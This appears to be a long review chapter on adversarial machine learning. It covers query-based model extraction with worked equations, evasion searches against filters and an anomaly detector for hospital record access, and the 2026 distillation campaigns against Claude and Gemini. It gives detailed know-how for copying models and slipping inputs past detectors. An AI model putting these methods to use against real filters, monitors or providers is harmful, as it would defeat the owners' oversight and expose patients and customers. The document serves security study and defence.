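Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker attempting evasion has to know how the model responds, because making an adversarial input normally means trying many inputs and adjusting each one to the model's response. The attacker must get this knowledge from a leak or from queries. In the four ATLAS cases they review (Clearview, Proofpoint, Kaspersky and the Chinese tax fraud), the attacker either had unlimited queries or could have obtained them, and they find no sign that the owners of the three systems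 open to queries tried to prevent unlimited querying.

They say published attacks usually assume the attacker has this access from the start. They trace the habit to a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye and two co-authors, who showed that most proposed defences only hid the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel, and that attackers could easily get around this. Athalye and his co-authors therefore wanted researchers to test defences against an attacker who knows the defence and can query the model freely.

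Eykholt and colleagues therefore argue that research starts at the exploitation stage and skips an earlier one at which the owner could have acted. They draw a comparison with login pages, which lock an account after a few wrong passwords. A model's owner could likewise log queries, limit them or block a suspicious account, and their experiments test whether probing is visible enough for this. Researchers have mostly focused on other defences. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's open-source toolbox either filter the inputs or try to make the model itself more robust.

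An attacker does not always need to know how the target model responds. In RAND's test, an attacker who knew neither the model's architecture nor its training data reduced its accuracy to 18 percent without sending it any queries. That attacker needed similar data and knowledge of the classifier's task, both of which are often public.

Their evidence of a bias in the field is also incomplete. They count 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023, but not how many of each kind the conferences received. Athalye's assumption is reasonable for testing whether a model is robust. It becomes misleading when someone uses the result to estimate how likely an attack is, because an attack that always works with full access may be one that nobody can carry out.

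### A hospital employee who wants to see a record

Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a paper by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2023), *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*. Hospitals generally let staff open any patient's record and look for improper access afterwards, since a delay in an emergency could be dangerous. Xu and colleagues obtained a year of access logs from a major hospital and trained models to flag suspicious entries. They then asked whether an employee could hide one improper access among others that look innocent. In their example, a paediatric nurse curious about an elderly woman's record first opens the records of several pregnant women, so that an adult patient no longer looks out of place.

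The model treats a week of logs as a network, G, that links staff to patient visits. It gives every link between an employee u and a visit v a score s, and flags the link if the score falls below a threshold θ. The employee wants to make the target access (u\*, v\*) and adds covering accesses (uᵢ, vᵢ) to disguise it. If G′ is the network with all the new links included, the attack succeeds completely when

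s(G′, u\*, v\*) > θ and s(G′, uᵢ, vᵢ) > θ for every i.

The second condition matters because covering accesses are useless if they trigger an alert themselves. An attacker with full knowledge of the model and the logs hid 60 percent of randomly chosen target accesses with 10 covering accesses in a week, and 77 percent with 50.

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker always knows the model's structure and parameters, because researchers have found ways to recover them through queries. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would send those queries. The hospital's IT staff run the detector, and a nurse who asked to use it would attract attention. An accomplice in the IT department could help, but that person could also bypass the detector altogether.

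Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows only part of the logs. Eykholt and colleagues report that success then fell from 77 to 70 percent for the target access and from 100 to 25 percent for the covering accesses. The target access therefore still usually goes undetected, but the covering accesses tend to get flagged, which could lead a reviewer to the employee.

Even partial knowledge would be hard to get. An average week in the data has 82,498 accesses, and Eykholt and colleagues assume the attacker knows 30 percent of them, or 24,749. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 and have to learn about more than 24,000 others in some other way. Xu and colleagues' own figures are even less favourable to the attacker. The 5,309 users in an average week each open about 16 different records, so 50 covering accesses would be three times a typical employee's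 total, which a simple count might detect.

The objection is stronger for the logs than for the model. Xu and colleagues found that their attacks transfer between different detection algorithms, so an employee might be able to use a surrogate model. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Xu and colleagues did not test an attacker who is wrong about the logs, so it is unclear whether a plausible guess about who usually treats whom would be enough.

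### Knowledge and delivery in RAND's study

Zhang and colleagues concluded that many attacks designed to hide objects from military AI are operationally infeasible, because the attacker needs to know too much and has no practical way to deliver the attack. Their experiments support the second reason better than the first.

In one study's scenario, one side searches for a valuable vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted radio traffic, and the other tries to hide it. To alter the camera's pixels directly, the hiding side would have to break into the enemy's network, where it could do worse damage. It therefore has to change the physical scene. The researchers designed colourful patches with full knowledge of three detection models, and digital versions reduced detection to almost nothing. They printed the patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Above roughly 100 feet,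 the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. At realistic distances, a patch might have to be as large as a football field.

They also calculated that a patch that hid the vehicle in 99 percent of frames would still reveal it once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames per second. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is doubtful when the frames are almost identical.

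With audio, cruder methods did better. A system for recognising Mandarin speakers was right 82 percent of the time. An attack that required full knowledge of a speech model reduced this to 70 percent. Lowering the recording's sampling rate, which required no knowledge of the model, reduced it to 32 percent. Zhang and colleagues added that the field was changing. FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack that used only queries, had succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of tests through the air, though in laboratory conditions.

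Smith and Ingram (2025) still cite the RAND study in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* when they write that academic attacks may fail in real situations. They think ordinary hacking of AI systems is often more practical if the attacker already has access to the victim's computers, which a customer account alone does not provide.

### Public services and open-weight models

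An attacker who is a chatbot customer faces none of the delivery problems RAND describes, because the text reaches the system exactly as written. The service's answers also give the attacker feedback. Eykholt and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to assume free queries where a service has to return answers to its users. They also concede that an attacker could send only harmless-looking queries, train a surrogate model on the answers, and prepare the attack offline.

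Recent work suggests that attacks requiring little inside knowledge have become common. Gu and colleagues' attack requires only the ability to query the model. *Towards Secure MLOps* mentions the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek created its V3 model with the help of repeated, unauthorised queries to OpenAI's models. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek extracted commercially valuable knowledge through a channel open to paying customers. The survey also describes generic changes to domain names that defeat most machine learning systems for detecting malware-generated domains, so the attack hardly depends on which system the victim uses.

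An attacker does not even need to query an open-weight model, because its developers publish the parameters. Smith and Ingram observe that many companies use pre-trained models, often from public repositories. An attacker who identifies the model behind a product can download it and start close to the top row of RAND's table. Free toolkits for generating adversarial inputs are also available, as *Towards Secure MLOps* points out, and the product's owner sees none of this work.

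Owners usually add their own instructions, filters and tools to the public model, and sometimes train it further, so an attack that works on the downloaded copy may fail on the product. At some point the attacker has to test the attack on the product itself. A failed test on the hospital's detector may reach a reviewer along with the employee's name. If the target is a public assistant, the attacker can open a separate account and test the attack on their own documents, long before the intended victim receives anything.

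## Probing: learning a model from its answers

An attacker with an account on a public service can use its answers to check whether an attack works. Each answer also reveals something about the function that produced it. If the model is simple enough, a few dozen answers reveal the whole function, which gives the attacker a copy that the owner cannot see or switch off.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how many answers an attacker needs to learn a model. They studied prediction services that Amazon, Google and several smaller companies had begun to offer, where a customer sends inputs to a model and pays a fraction of a cent for each answer. Their counts are ten years old and come from small models, but the mathematics behind them still holds for any model that returns scores.

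### Three queries for three unknowns

A logistic classifier, like the mail filter described earlier, returns the score

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + β))).

Rearranging this gives

ln(y / (1 − y)) = w · x + β.

The attacker chose x and received y, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries recover all of them if no equation follows from the others.

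Suppose the classifier has two features, with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.6. The attacker sends three inputs.

| Input | Score returned | ln(y / (1 − y)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.646 | 0.6 | β = 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | 0.931 | 2.6 | First weight = 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.401 | −0.4 | Second weight = −0.4 − 0.6 = −1 |

The first input cancels both weights and leaves only the constant. The score for each of the other two includes only one weight. The copy now returns the same score as the original for every input, including those the attacker never sent.

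The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in one batch. A classifier trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a hundred, if both use the same features. Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on six classifiers with between two and 112 features. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs they tried. At Google's minimum price at the time, a copy would have cost less than ten cents.

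They also tried the method on live services, against models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Another Amazon model was harder to copy because the service sorted each number into a bin before passing it to the model, and did not disclose the bins' edges. The researchers found each edge by varying one number at a time until the score jumped. That copy took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Hidden preparation of the inputs had protected the classifier fairly well in RAND's test, but here it only made copying more expensive.

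### Neural networks and decision trees

The equations stop being linear when a model chooses among more than two classes or passes its inputs through a hidden layer, as a neural network does. The attacker then can't solve them by subtraction and instead uses a program to search for parameters that reproduce all the recorded scores, much as in training.

For logistic models with several classes, this still gives a perfect copy from no more than one query per unknown parameter. Neural networks take more queries. In an attack by Tramèr and colleagues on a network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2 percent of realistic inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96 percent. The search can also end at parameters that work well but differ from the original's.

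A decision tree has no such equation. It puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether its size is above 40, until the input reaches a leaf, an end point with a fixed label and score. The attacker can use this pair to identify the leaf. In the paper's example, an input of size 50 reaches one leaf, while sizes 0 and 100 reach two others. The attacker repeatedly halves the gaps between these sizes and finds that the first leaf covers sizes above 40 and up to 60. The attacker then does the same for the other features and moves on to the neighbouring leaves.

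BigML, a company that let its customers charge for predictions, made this easier by accepting inputs with missing values. Such an input stops partway down the tree, so the attacker can work out the tests layer by layer from the top. The researchers copied eight trees this way, using between 1,150 and 29,609 queries each, and every copy matched its original on more than 99.6 percent of the inputs tested.

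### Rounding or hiding the scores

An obvious defence is to return less information. If the service in the two-feature example rounds its scores to three decimal places, as in the table, the attacker calculates weights of 2.001 and −1.003 and a constant of 0.602, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. With two decimal places, the weights come out at 1.97 and −1.02. With only one, they are 1.79 and −0.81, and the constant is 0.41. Even this crude copy puts the decision boundary in roughly the right place, crossing the second axis at 0.5 instead of 0.6.

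Rounding causes larger errors when scores are close to 0 or 1. Scores of 0.9996 and 0.9999 correspond to values of w · x + β of about 7.8 and 9.2, but both round to 1.000, which the formula cannot convert into a number. An attacker can avoid the problem by choosing inputs that produce scores near the middle of the range.

Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues support this for logistic models with several classes. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect, and rounding to two or three weakened the attack but left it far more effective than an attack without scores. Rounding hindered the attack on trees more. For most of the classification trees, three or four decimal places were too few, because the attack could no longer tell some leaves apart.

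If the service returns only labels, the three inputs from the example produce "yes", "yes" and "no", which don't give the attacker equations to solve. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed in 2005 that an attacker can still recover a linear classifier. The input (0, 0) gets a yes and (0, 1) gets a no, so the boundary lies between them. The attacker tries (0, 0.5), which gets a yes, then (0, 0.75), which gets a no, and keeps halving the interval. Ten queries locate the crossing point, 0.6, to within a thousandth. A second search along the other axis finds a crossing at −0.3. The boundary is the straight line through these two points.

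This takes a little over twenty queries instead of three, and it recovers slightly less. A classifier with weights of 4 and −2 and a constant of 1.2 would give the same labels as the original, so the attacker learns where the boundary is but not how quickly the score changes around it. Someone who only wants to get past a filter doesn't need to know how quickly the score changes.

Lowd and Meek's method works only for linear classifiers with two classes. For other models, Tramèr and colleagues trained copies on the labels the models returned. In the most successful version, the attacker trains a copy on a first batch of labels, finds the inputs the copy is least certain about, sends those to the real model, and retrains the copy, working in rounds. But for neural networks, choosing inputs this way worked hardly any better than picking them at random.

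| Model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, two classes | 41, for a perfect copy | 827, for over 99% agreement; about 2,050 with Lowd and Meek's method |
| Logistic, several classes | 260, for a perfect copy | 26,000, for over 99.9% agreement |
| Neural network with 20 hidden nodes | 5,410, for over 99.9% agreement | 108,200, for about 99% agreement |
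| Decision tree | 1,150 to 29,609 (range), for over 99.6% agreement | Not tested |

Hiding the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries by 20 to 100. At 50 cents per thousand queries, copying even the neural network cost only about 54 dollars. The added expense may matter less than the record left for the defender, which is far longer for 100,000 queries than for 41.

### Surrogates and transfer

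An attacker who wants to evade a model rarely needs a copy this accurate. Tramèr and colleagues describe surrogates of neural networks that Nicolas Papernot and others built in work from the same year. The surrogates agreed with the originals on only about 80 percent of inputs, but altered inputs that fooled a surrogate were still very likely to fool the original.

The crude copy from one-decimal scores shows how this transfer can work and how it can fail. Suppose the attacker wants an input that gets a "no". The copy gives (0, 0.55) a no, but the real classifier gives it a yes, because the input falls between their two boundaries. At (0, 0.8), both give a no. An attacker with an imperfect copy can allow for its errors by moving the input well past the copy's boundary. The larger change can be a problem if the input also has to look normal to a person or keep working as malware.

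*Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of conference slides for security testers by Pearce and Severi, calls a functionally equivalent copy of a model "the most fundamental attack primitive", a basic step on which other attacks build. It recommends making one "all the time". The model's owner sees only the queries used to train the copy and, later, the finished attack input, perhaps months apart and from different accounts.

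Working on a copy also helps with model inversion. An earlier attack had needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face from a face-recognition model, or some 800,000 for all 40 people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the inversion on the copy. The faces looked the same as those from an attack with full access to the original. An owner watching only for the repeated adjustments typical of inversion would have missed the attack, because the attacker made all those adjustments on their own computer.

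Nguyen advises against aiming for a perfectly accurate copy because owners keep retuning their models. This makes a surrogate that the attacker can rebuild with little effort more useful than a replica that takes a lot of work.

### The scores in Proofpoint's email headers

The best-documented case of a surrogate built against a commercial security product is the attack on Proofpoint's email filter. Researchers at Silent Break Security presented it in 2019 at DerbyCon, a hacker conference. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the flaw's entry in a public register of software vulnerabilities, links to their code. The code carries the user name that Will Pearce later put on the slides just quoted.

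Proofpoint's email filter scored each incoming message and wrote details of the score into the message's header, a block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Customers used these details to see how the filter had reached its verdicts. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) identifies a way for outsiders to read them too, although outsiders can't normally see the header of a message in someone else's inbox. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the filter could score the message and pass it on to the customer's mail server, which found no such recipient and returned the message to its sender with the scores still in the header.

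The sender now had the text of an email and the filter's score for it, which together make a training example. With enough of these pairs, the researchers trained a copy of the classifier and studied it to find out what raised or lowered a score. AVID (2023), a public database of failures in AI systems, records that they used what they found to write malicious emails that received favourable scores and got past the live system.

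Proofpoint did not dispute that attackers could use the scores to train a copy, but it rated the flaw low in severity, at 3.7 out of ten. The copied value was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. The engine that produced it checked only for spam, while other components handled viruses and malware. Most customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from one batch of messages would not match it. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes.

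Scoring by recipient is the most persuasive of these defences, because what the attacker learns from one address may not hold for another. The frequent updates are less convincing, because a new rule against this morning's spam may not change how the filter weighs ordinary words, and Proofpoint gives no figures for how quickly a copy of the filter would become useless. If the researchers did get past the live filter by studying the interim score, that score cannot have been irrelevant. But the account of the evasion originates with the researchers and the response comes from the vendor, so both sides had reasons to present the case in their own favour.

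Customers could fix the problem by having the filter reject messages to invalid recipients at the start, or by removing the score details from the headers. Proofpoint says removing the details does not affect how well the product works.

### Distillation campaigns in 2026

In distillation, a developer trains one language model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, records the answers, and adjusts the student until it produces similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes model extraction when a competitor does it without permission. Three American companies disclosed such attempts within two weeks of each other in February 2026.

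Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Google's model Gemini. Gemini reasons in intermediate steps before it answers, and users normally see only a summary of them. The attackers tried to make it write out the steps in full in the user's language, apparently to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning.

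On the same day, 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In June it made a further accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, which is summarised in Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories. The September figures below come from The Straits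 Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Accused laboratory | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Not given | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Not given | Part of about 24,000 |
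| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Not given | Part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 |
| Moonshot AI | September | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380, for ten days of relayed requests |
| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu | September | Over 3.4 million | June and July | 273, for one part of the campaign |

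The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time and don't fit together easily. If both are right, more than 120 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, or over two million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly three million a day. The fall from 25,000 accounts to 3,500 is harder to explain, unless the smaller number refers only to accounts in use at the peak.

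The campaigns disclosed in February mostly targeted Claude's coding, tool use, and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which provides a reward signal for training another model, and rewrite politically sensitive questions so that censors would accept them. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business customer might write such a prompt, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, a pattern a provider can see only by comparing accounts.

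Some of the accounts DeepSeek used shared payment methods and sent traffic in sync, and request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at the company. Data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

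By September some of the accused had allegedly found a different source of prompts. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data, and that Moonshot's customers believed the answers came from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Real customers ask about many subjects in their own words, so this traffic would lack the repetition that had exposed the earlier campaigns. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* adds that another laboratory, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors. A laboratory that gets its data this way sends no queries for the provider to detect.

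*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports on the June accusation for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who pointed out that distillation is common in the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect its monopoly. His remarks address the charge that distillation is illegitimate as a method, but not the charge of using thousands of false accounts to get around a ban. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) similarly treats the February accusations as part of an old dispute over where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

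Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the figures and attributions come from the companies that made the accusations. Anthropic used its February post to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Retellings have also broadened the accusations. Mahmood (2026) told the House committee on China that all the major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. But Google attributed the extraction attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, without singling out any country.

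### Copying a behaviour and copying a model

A large number of exchanges does not mean that anyone has copied Claude or Gemini in the way the logistic classifier was copied with three queries. The methods of 2016 would be impractical for finding the parameters of a large language model. At one query per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would require 100 billion queries, more than 600 times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. An exchange contains far more text than a row of scores, but an attacker cannot turn that text into equations and solve them in the same way.

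Distillation has a narrower goal. Tramèr and colleagues measured how often their copies disagreed with the original, first on inputs resembling the training data and then on inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possibilities. These two measures help explain the difference. A student model trained on a teacher's coding answers may do well by the first measure for coding tasks and badly everywhere else, which might satisfy a competitor selling a coding assistant.

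Anthropic's warnings imply that the copies are partial. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, whereas a complete copy would refuse the same requests. In a memo reported by ASIS International, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed more modestly that distillation could let foreign companies release products that seem comparable on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

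How much the students gained remains unclear. Alibaba and Moonshot already had capable models and engineers, and nobody outside the companies can compare a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that all seven laboratories targeted Anthropic's generally available models, not its more restricted model, Mythos. Yet the June letter had presented Alibaba's campaign as a way for Qwen to acquire some of Mythos's abilities. Answers from a weaker Claude model could perhaps help a student develop some of those abilities, but they cannot show how Mythos would have answered.

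### Whether breaking in is easier

Stealing a model with thousands of accounts and millions of queries is laborious and yields only an imitation, while the original is a file on a computer. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, first printed in 2020), Bruce Schneier argues that attackers will usually go after the computer. He compares machine learning with cryptography, where academics publish mathematical attacks on ciphers but real intruders mostly exploit flaws in the surrounding software. In his view, a system that is vulnerable to model theft through queries is even more vulnerable to someone who hacks the machine where the model is stored. Likewise, an attacker who can break in and swap the labels for "turtle" and "gun" doesn't need to design a toy turtle that a classifier mistakes for a gun.

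Schneier recognises that querying a system is much safer than breaking into a network, because the attacker is using the system as intended, and that it may scale better than hacking one computer at a time. Google Threat Intelligence Group goes further, saying that for many models offered as services, intrusion is "no longer required" to steal what makes them valuable.

For the small models of 2016, queries were clearly the better method, since breaking into Amazon would have cost far more than the seven cents that bought a perfect copy of the digit classifier. For large language models, the better method depends on what the attacker wants. Stolen parameters would reproduce every ability of the original, including those that no one thought to ask about, and the attacker could run the model without training anything. Queries produce only an approximation, and the attacker has to pay for both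 the answers and the student's training. But an attacker who mainly wants a model that is better at coding can start by opening an account with a credit card and a false name.

The 2026 disclosures suggest that several well-funded laboratories found this second route worth taking. The models' defences also seem to have influenced which ones they targeted. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to extract the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but gave up because its protections were harder to defeat, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Still, the disclosures are a poor guide to how often attackers choose queries over intrusion, because providers can count queries in their own logs, whereas a successful theft of parameters might go unnoticed or unannounced.

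Schneier's argument is stronger as advice about defence. Clearview's exposed server was an ordinary configuration error, and Proofpoint's scores reached outsiders because mail servers returned undeliverable messages. Customers could stop that leak by changing a setting, without changing the classifier. A company that sells access to a language model has no equivalent setting, because its customers want the same answers the attacker is collecting.

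## The loop between observing outputs and delivering inputs

An attacker who wants to get one particular input past a model usually has to choose each input based on the answers to earlier ones. The attacker sends an input, observes the answer, updates an estimate of where the decision boundary lies, and chooses the next input. The cycle stops when an input gets the answer the attacker wants. A competitor who distils a language model, by contrast, can write all the prompts in advance and collect the answers in any order.

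If xₜ is the input sent on turn t and yₜ is the answer, the attacker chooses

xₜ₊₁ = g(x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ),

where g is the attacker's search rule. The three queries that copied the logistic classifier needed no such rule, since none of them depended on an earlier answer.

In a conventional intrusion, attackers usually use different means for reconnaissance and delivery. The attackers who breached Target could study the company's supplier pages with a search engine, but they needed an infected email to get into the computers of Fazio, one of its suppliers. When attackers target a model, they can use the same query for both. If a content filter lets an altered image through, the attacker has delivered it. If the filter blocks the image, the attacker still learns which side of the filter's decision boundary it lies on, unless the system hides or delays its verdict.

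Ordinary intruders also learn from failure, but more slowly. The sender of the 2009 emails to Lockheed Martin made three attempts in three weeks and used a new exploit for the last. Researchers copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service sent about nine queries a second. They sent these queries before any successful attack, whereas the loop in NVIDIA's kill chain begins only after a hijack.

### Searching with scores and with labels

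Suppose the two-feature classifier with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.6 is a filter that blocks any input scoring 0.5 or more. The attacker starts from (0, 0), which the filter blocks, and wants a similar input that passes. In a score-based search, the attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the score falls, and otherwise discards it.

| Input tried | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.646 | Blocked; starting point |
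| (0.25, 0) | 0.750 | Blocked; score rose, so the attacker discards the change |
| (0, 0.25) | 0.587 | Blocked; score fell, so the attacker keeps the change |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.525 | Blocked; score fell again |
| (0, 0.75) | 0.463 | Passed |

If the system returned only labels, the first four answers would all have been "blocked". The attacker therefore usually finds an input that passes, such as (0, 1), and applies the halving search described earlier to the line between it and (0, 0). The table shows the search approaching the point where the label flips, x₂ = 0.6.

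| Query | x₂ | Label | Where the flip must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Blocked | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Passed | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Passed | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Blocked | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.6006 | Passed | 0.5996 to 0.6006 |

The attacker then uses the upper end of the last interval, which is the passing input closest to the blocked one along that line.

This search takes few queries because there are only two features and the boundary is straight, so two crossing points determine the whole boundary. For a linear classifier with d features, the attacker needs d crossing points. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features, so at ten queries per crossing point the attacker would send more than 30,000 queries. A neural network's boundary also curves, so a crossing point in one region helps little in locating the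 boundary elsewhere.

Attackers who target image classifiers look only for a part of the decision boundary close to the original image. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes the pattern that most label-only attacks follow. The attacker picks a direction in which to change the image and measures how far away the boundary is, usually by binary search. The attacker then tries slightly different directions to find those in which the boundary is closer, moves that way, and measures again.

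The number of features still affects how many queries an attack needs, because it determines how many directions there are to try. In the guarantees that Debenedetti and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a measure of how far the search is from settling shrinks in proportion to d/T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. An input with ten times as many features may therefore take ten times as many rounds, each with many queries. These are upper limits, and practical attacks can need far fewer queries by exploiting the regularity of images. The first label-only attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later ones cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

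### How many queries an attack takes

To find out how visible probing is, Eykholt and colleagues first counted the queries an attacker needs when nobody tries to stop the attack. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it 100 times. Each attack started from an image the network had classified correctly and continued until the network assigned any wrong label.

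The white-box attacker used projected gradient descent, the method Lohn used on the photograph of Healy Hall. The black-box attacker, who saw only scores, used the Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help the attack. The researchers repeated both attacks on a second model that had been through adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data.

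| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average queries, white-box | Average queries, black-box with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 6.7 | 63 |
| Adversarial training | 82.6% | 21 | 72 |

Every attack succeeded. Against the ordinary model, the black-box attacker, who had no access to the gradient, needed about nine times as many queries as the white-box attacker, but 63 queries are still very few for a service that answers several each second. Adversarial training tripled the number of queries the white-box attack needed. Its effect on the black-box attack is unclear because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two averages, 52 to 75 and 58 to 86, overlap widely.

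These figures are probably low for a real service. The images are tiny, there are only ten classes, and any mistake counted as a success, whereas a fraudster may need the model to return one particular answer. The perfect success rate is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' separate test using the same limit on the size of the changes. In that test, the adversarially trained model still classified 52 percent of images correctly under the white-box attack and 81 percent under the Square Attack. One possible explanation is that the 100 trials applied the limit afresh in each round, so the combined changes could exceed it.

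Adversarial training also has a cost for legitimate users. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a simple rule for when it pays off. If a model has accuracy A, a more robust version loses z of that accuracy, and a share p of all inputs are attacks, the two versions cause equal losses when

A × p = z.

The rule leaves out the cost of training and assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that a successful attack does only as much harm as an ordinary mistake. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, A is 0.931 and z is 0.105, so more than 11 percent of all inputs would have to be attacks to break even. Raff and colleagues point out that a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. In their fuller model, if it does a hundred times as much harm, the break-even share falls to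 about 0.13 percent. A bank checking for fraud might face that share of attacks, but a company that sorts holiday photographs almost certainly does not.

Attacks on larger images that used only the model's predicted labels took more queries. Debenedetti and colleagues tested several on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They counted how many queries each attack needed before the median change to the image was small enough, measured by either its overall size or the largest change to any single colour value. Their last column counts "flagged" queries, which the model still put in the class the attacker was trying to escape.

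| Attack | Measure of change | Median queries | Of which flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall size | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | Overall size | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | Overall size | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | Overall size | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | Largest single change | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | Largest single change | 328 | 244 |

RayS needs so few queries because it moves every colour value up or down by the same amount and reverses the direction for whole rectangles of the image at once. This leaves far fewer directions to try. The trade-off is that RayS can't find very small changes, and with enough queries HopSkipJump finds smaller ones. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, because the changes RayS finds are probably small enough for a real attacker.

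### Queries that raise an alarm

A count of queries measures an attacker's cost fairly if every query costs the same, as on a service that charges a fixed fee. On a social network that filters sexual images, however, a harmless photograph costs the sender almost nothing, while a blocked one may lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

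where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the model flags, c₀ is the small cost of sending anything at all, and c_flagged is the additional penalty for a flagged query. At least half the queries in every attack in the table were flagged.

Halving does poorly by this measure. In the two-feature example, the filter blocks five of the ten queries. The attacker could instead start at (0, 1), where inputs pass, and move towards the boundary in steps of 0.001 until the filter blocks one. This is the same problem as the classic puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg to break. An attacker who can accept two blocks can take large steps until the first block, then go back one large step and continue in small ones.

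| Way of finding the flip at 0.6 | Queries | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 5 |
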